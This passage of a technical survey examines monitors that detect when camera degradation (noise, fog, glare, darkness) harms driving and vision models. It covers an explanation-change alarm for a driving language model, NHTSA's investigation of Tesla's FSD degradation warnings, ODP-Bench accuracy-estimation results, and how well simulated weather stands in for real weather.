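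In one typical failure, the model explained on the clean image that it would keep a distance from the vehicle directly ahead. After severe noise was added, it planned to continue in its lane because nothing needed attention. It stated both plans with equal confidence, so the problem was noticeable from the change between the two explanations but not from the wording of either one alone.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore count any change in the explanation, even of a single word, as an alarm. They call an outcome unsafe if the new path differs from the clean-image path by more than 5 metres. The paths differed by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed.

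| Change to the images | Unsafe paths | Detection rate | False alarm rate | AUROC | Rise in average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 | 0.01 m |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 | 0.30 m |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 | 0.06 m |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 | 0.09 m |
| Darkness | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.754 | 0.05 m |
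| Glare | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 0.813 | 0.06 m |

The AUROC is based on how similar the words in the two explanations are, not on the yes-or-no alarm. The signal is weakest under severe noise, where warnings matter most. Under that noise, the path moved by 8.6 metres on average even when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that when the images become unreadable, the language part of the model produces likely-sounding phrases that no longer reflect what the cameras show. In heavy fog, the alarm missed 40% of the unsafe paths, which amounts to about 380 of the 1,996 scenes.

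The last column compares the planned paths with the ones the cars actually drove. The average error was 2.00 metres on clean images and 2.09 in heavy fog, a small increase given that nearly half the paths in heavy fog count as unsafe. A path can differ from the clean-image path and still be as close to the driven path, or closer.

The 5-metre limit may also be less serious than it sounds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe it as enough for a car to cross several lanes at highway speed, but their formula appears to combine the differences at all 64 points into one distance, so 5 metres would correspond to a typical gap of 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres, at each point. The detection rates therefore measure how well the alarm finds changed plans, and only indirectly how well it finds dangerous ones.

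This monitor cannot yet work in a car because it compares each corrupted image with its clean original, and a car in fog has no clean version of the scene. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from consecutive frames, or training a small classifier to predict large path changes from the explanation alone, but they have tested neither. Comparing consecutive frames could miss thickening fog, which may change each frame too little to trigger an alarm. It could also raise a false alarm when a vehicle turns off the road, because the correct explanation then changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also suggest deliberately disturbing the incoming image and checking whether the explanation changes, which needs no clean original but requires running the model again.

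The model is also too slow, taking 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel 240 to 450 metres in that time, and the 6.4-second plan would expire before the model finished computing it.

None of the six standard image filters, such as light blurring, gave a statistically significant improvement, so filtering was not a good substitute for an alarm. The filters reduced the path change by 9.8 metres where it was above 30 metres, but increased it by 7.9 metres where it was below 10 metres. Filtering every frame could therefore do harm in mild conditions, and filtering only after an alarm would require a monitor that can judge severity.

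### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software includes a monitor of this kind, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether it works. FSD steers and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the camera images aren't clear enough.

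In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It had identified nine incidents by then and is examining six more that may be related. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall.

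In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the warnings came at the last moment or not at all. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor thus failed at the same time as the driving software, when the driver most needed an independent warning.

Tesla started work on an update to the system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

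These incidents can't provide a detection rate, because NHTSA selected incidents that ended in crashes and has not published how often the system warned drivers in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, treats warning time as a central question. It asks Tesla to divide the sequence into separate intervals for each kind of poor visibility:

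- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to keep driving or hand over control
- from the first detection to the alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

In the braking example, t is the sum of the first and third intervals. A fast detector is of little use if the software delays the alert or the driver doesn't notice it. The letter mentions that in 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and asks for the reasons and any safety tests. It also notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

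NHTSA also requests the thresholds for two versions of the detection software, their counts of correct and false detections, and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust. It asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. These requests don't establish how Tesla set its thresholds or whether it accepted more misses to avoid false alarms.

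Little of Tesla's side is public. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. It did not immediately comment to Reuters on the March upgrade. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), one of Tesla's answers is entirely confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla also asked the agency to withhold marked data on eight incidents.

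Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those about alert thresholds and the details of each crash. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and news reports up to early December mention neither a recall nor a closure.

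## From synthetic corruptions to natural changes

The Tesla crashes happened in real glare, fog and dust, but developers mostly tune monitors on simulated versions of these conditions. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out that real fog usually comes with fewer vehicles and pedestrians on the streets, which simulated fog does not reproduce. Monitors that do well on simulated fog therefore still need to be tested on natural changes.

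### ODP-Bench

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, ran ten label-free methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, two of which contain text instead of images. The methods include ATC, DoC, the nuclear norm, MaNo, neighbourhood invariance, agreement-on-the-line and two versions of optimal transport. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by a method's score and by true accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

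ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1. If a method ranks four models correctly except for swapping the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The table shows the four methods that did best overall. The last column shows how many of the ten methods scored above 0.7, the threshold Yu and colleagues use for effectiveness.

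| Test images | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Transport with a cut-off | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.818 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.839 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.617 | 0.740 | 0.530 | 0.839 | 2 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected photographs) | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.845 | 0.986 | 5 |
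| FMoW (satellite images, new years and regions) | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.299 | 0.955 | 4 |
| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital) | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.513 | 0.668 | 2 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 | −0.853 | 1 |

The methods usually did well on simulated corruptions, but their performance on natural changes varied greatly. ATC and agreement ranked models almost perfectly on re-collected photographs, but agreement ranked them in roughly reverse order on tissue slides. An operator could invert a reversed ranking, but would first need labels to discover that it was reversed.

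Video is another weak point. On ImageNet-Vid, which consists of video frames, ATC scored −0.095 and DoC −0.690, although the nuclear norm reached 0.712.

Only two methods were effective on TinyImageNet-C, a set of 64-pixel-wide images, fewer than on the other simulated sets. Neighbourhood invariance became less reliable on both ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C as severity rose, possibly because severe corruption hides so much of the object that the model misclassifies all the altered copies in the same way. The scores at severity 5 may therefore understate how well the methods work near a tolerance of five points, where corruption is milder.

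The chest X-ray result is weaker evidence than it looks. The test set contains 661 images from a single subgroup of sick women, picked because models tend to do worst on it. The 30 models come from only six combinations of network and starting weights, each trained five times. The result shows that these methods can fail on medical images, but not how well they would work on a hospital's ordinary mix of patients.

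### Changes of style

| Test images | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Transport with a cut-off | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.961 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.987 | 4 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.859 | 0.885 | 4 |
| PACS (four styles) | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.825 | 0.636 | 5 |
| OfficeHome (four styles) | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.933 | 5 |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 0.841 | 0.433 | 0.235 | 0.874 | 2 |

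Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods become less effective as styles grow more complex and diverse. The number of styles can't fully explain this, because four methods still work on ImageNet-R, which mixes art, cartoons, toys and video games. DomainNet also has 345 classes, compared with seven in PACS, and its models had to handle two unseen styles instead of one.

The results also depend on how a model was pretrained. ATC, neighbourhood invariance and transport worked better on PACS for models that started from CLIP than for those with ordinary labelled pretraining. Agreement worked best with labelled pretraining.

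### Ranking many models and following one

ODP-Bench compares many models on one dataset, while a monitor follows one model through changing conditions. A method can also achieve a high rank correlation when all its estimates are wrong by the same amount. Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% in fog, and a method estimates 95%, 85% and 75%. The ranking is correct, so ρ is 1, but every estimate is 15 points too high. If the first model was 97% accurate on source data and the tolerance is five points, the monitor raises no alarm even though accuracy has fallen by 17 points.

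Rank correlation can also be low when each accuracy estimate is good enough for an alarm. If all the models have nearly the same accuracy, errors of a percentage point or two can scramble their ranking.

How the nuclear norm compares with ATC depends heavily on the test. Its rank correlation on ImageNet-C was only 0.596, far below ATC's 0.933. But when Deng and colleagues followed individual models across the corrupted versions of ImageNet, the nuclear norm tracked accuracy better than ATC did. The two studies used different severities and measures, but Deng and colleagues' test is much closer to what a monitor does.

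Yoo and colleagues report how far their estimates were from the measured values. They fitted regressions on altered copies of several datasets, then used them to estimate a detector's mean average precision on another, unaltered dataset. The alterations were either ImageNet-C corruptions or ordinary augmentations, such as rotations and colour shifts. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points, averaged over four detectors.

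| Signal | Vehicles, augmentations | Vehicles, corruptions | Pedestrians, augmentations | Pedestrians, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| ATC | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Yoo and colleagues' box comparison | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Yoo and colleagues consider the corruptions more realistic, but fitting on them gave larger errors for all three signals. This may be because the corrupted copies lowered precision to almost zero, so the regression covered a range that unaltered datasets may rarely reach. Developers who fit a regression for mild natural changes may get better results by leaving out the most severe corruptions.

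### Why natural changes are harder

In a corruption set, every image in a batch has the same kind of corruption. If noise hides fine detail, it tends to lower both confidence and accuracy, so confidence alone can track the drop in accuracy. Images from a new wildlife camera can differ in background, lighting, viewing angle and species all at once, and these changes can push confidence in opposite directions.

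Simulation also keeps the correct labels fixed, while a natural change can alter how appearance relates to the label. Yu and colleagues suggest that nine methods worked on NICO++ because its new backgrounds mostly change the images rather than this relation. Whether a dataset is easy or hard therefore does not depend only on whether its changes are synthetic or natural.

Spurious cues are a third cause. Most of the blond people in the CelebA training photographs are women, so a classifier learns to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. It then labels blond men "not blond" with high confidence. No method was effective on these cases. Adding fog to the training photographs would not expose this problem, because blond men would be as rare in the foggy copies as in the originals.

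Yu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the spurious cues, rather than to the test photographs all belonging to one class. They tested five methods on PACS one class at a time, where no strong spurious cue links class and style, and ATC still scored between 0.737 and 0.878.

A change in the class mix can make optimal transport underestimate accuracy, and it can also reverse the method's ranking of models. Suppose 30% of the source images belong to class 1, but all the new images do. A model that is right on 90% of the new images assigns 90% of them to class 1. If its predictions are fully confident, transport moves 60% of its predictions to restore the old mix and so estimates an accuracy of 40%. For an equally confident model that is right on only 40% of the new images, transport moves 10% of the predictions and estimates an accuracy of 90%. The better model gets the lower estimate,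 which fits the correlation of −0.922 for plain transport on the photographs of blond men.

### Simulated and real weather

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 labelled driving images for *ACDC*, about 1,000 each in real fog, night, rain and snow. They drove each route again in clear daytime weather and used GPS to match every image with a clear view of the same scene. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by the total area they cover, then averages over classes.

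HRNet, a segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images, had a mean IoU of 80.4% on Cityscapes and 38.4% in ACDC's fog. The new camera and Swiss roads could account for part of that drop. Training on simulated fog didn't help. A model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6% in real fog, compared with 46.4% for RefineNet trained on clear images. A method that also used real fog images reached 51.2%.

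In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well under simulated corruption also do well on ACDC. They applied the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes at severity 3 and correlated the models' scores on the corrupted images with their scores on ACDC.

| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
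|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Squaring the correlations gives an R² of 0.75 for snow but only 0.12 for fog. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The fog overlay reduces contrast equally at every distance, which may be why it matches real fog poorly. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

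Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That is reasonable for the average, but developers of a fog monitor can't rely on it. The correlations also describe how the models rank, not how much accuracy each one loses, and the study didn't test any monitor.

Earlier work on ImageNet reached a similar result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found no synthetic change that correlated highly with all the natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

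A model can also mistake simulated weather for a different kind of weather. In *A-BDD* (2024), a classifier trained on real weather images from ACDC labelled 46% of images with the lightest simulated rain as fog and only about 10% as rain. A monitor trained on simulated rain could make similar mistakes on real images.

More convincing images don't fully close the gap between simulated and real weather. Mohamed and Huang built a fog simulator whose images people preferred to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. But pretraining detectors on its fog hurt their performance when they were then trained on real fog at the usual learning rate. With a learning rate ten times as high, pretraining improved mean average precision by up to 1.2 points over training on real fog alone.

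### Monitoring signals in real weather

A few studies have tested monitoring signals as well as accuracy. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested networks trained on Cityscapes on that dataset, on Indian roads and on ACDC. For recent models, segmentation error relative to the best model on Cityscapes roughly doubled from Cityscapes to ACDC, while relative calibration error rose about 40-fold. Temperature scaling fitted on Cityscapes helped only a little, as it did on simulated corruptions.

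They also tested whether a network's average confidence over an image could separate the new datasets from Cityscapes. A small, older ResNet-18 did this best, and more accurate networks did worse. This may be acceptable in a monitor of harmful shifts, because a network that performs better on snowy images should lose less confidence on them.

ACDC includes a test of confidence. Its annotators marked the regions they couldn't identify from the bad-weather image alone, and the score rewards low confidence in those regions and high confidence elsewhere. In real fog, RefineNet scored 60.6% with its softmax confidence, which was worse than the 63.6% it scored with full confidence everywhere, equivalent to having no confidence signal. Perfect knowledge of the unclear regions would have given 67.9%.

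Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a monitor entirely on simulated damage and then tried it on real weather. From a single image, the monitor estimates the severity s of 12 kinds of damage, each from 0 to 1, and combines them into a health index:

H = Π (1 − sᵢ)^wᵢ

The weight w is larger for more dangerous corruptions. Fog has a weight of 1.30, so fog alone lowers the index below the alarm threshold of 0.8 at a severity of about 0.16.

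Aher tested a detector on simulated damage and counted a 20% relative drop in its mean average precision as a failure. Seven kinds of damage caused a failure, and the monitor raised an alarm before each one. It also raised an alarm for the other five kinds, which never caused a failure even at full severity, so those are false alarms if 20% is the tolerance.

Without any training on real weather images, the monitor then identified fog, rain and snow in DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs, with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. This is good evidence that the ability to recognise weather carries over from simulation. It doesn't establish that the alarms carry over too, because Aher didn't compare the index with the detector's accuracy on those photographs. DAWN also consists of bad-weather images, so it can't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm in clear weather.

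None of these studies measured how often an alarm detected real weather that lowered accuracy beyond a set tolerance, or how often it sounded in harmless weather. ACDC would be a poor dataset for measuring false alarms because Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their recordings with intense bad weather, which excludes light haze and drizzle.

### What simulation can still provide

*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses simulated fog to find the point at which detection begins to fail, because real fog images rarely come with a measured visibility. Simulation lets developers change the visibility while keeping everything else in the scene the same.

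Labelling new photographs also takes a long time. ACDC took an average of 3.3 hours per image to annotate, or more than 13,000 hours in total. Simulated copies of labelled photographs need no new annotation.

It is hard to collect many images of rare conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a well-known test set, contains only 101 real images. If a classifier were right on 80% of 101 independent images, the 95% margin of error would be about ±8 percentage points, too wide to check a tolerance of five points.

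Some newer datasets combine real photographs with controlled conditions. For ImageNet-ES, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) photographed 2,000 images from an existing labelled set with a real camera under many light and sensor settings, producing 202,000 photographs. The photographs cover exposure and sensor noise better than software does, but they don't cover weather. *WeatherBench* (2025) pairs photographs of rain, snow and haze with clear views of the same scenes, using artificial haze and adjustable rain outdoors. It is meant for training image restoration, and its scenes contain no moving objects, so it can't represent traffic. Developers could still use the pairs, without labels, to check whether a monitoring signal responds to physical haze as it does to simulated haze.

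Developers can use simulation to find which severities are harmful and to set a first threshold, then test that threshold on real images before relying on it. Aher proposes measuring visibility, dirt on the lens, lighting and the model's performance together. Developers could then plot a monitor's alarms against the real loss of accuracy, from light haze to thick fog.
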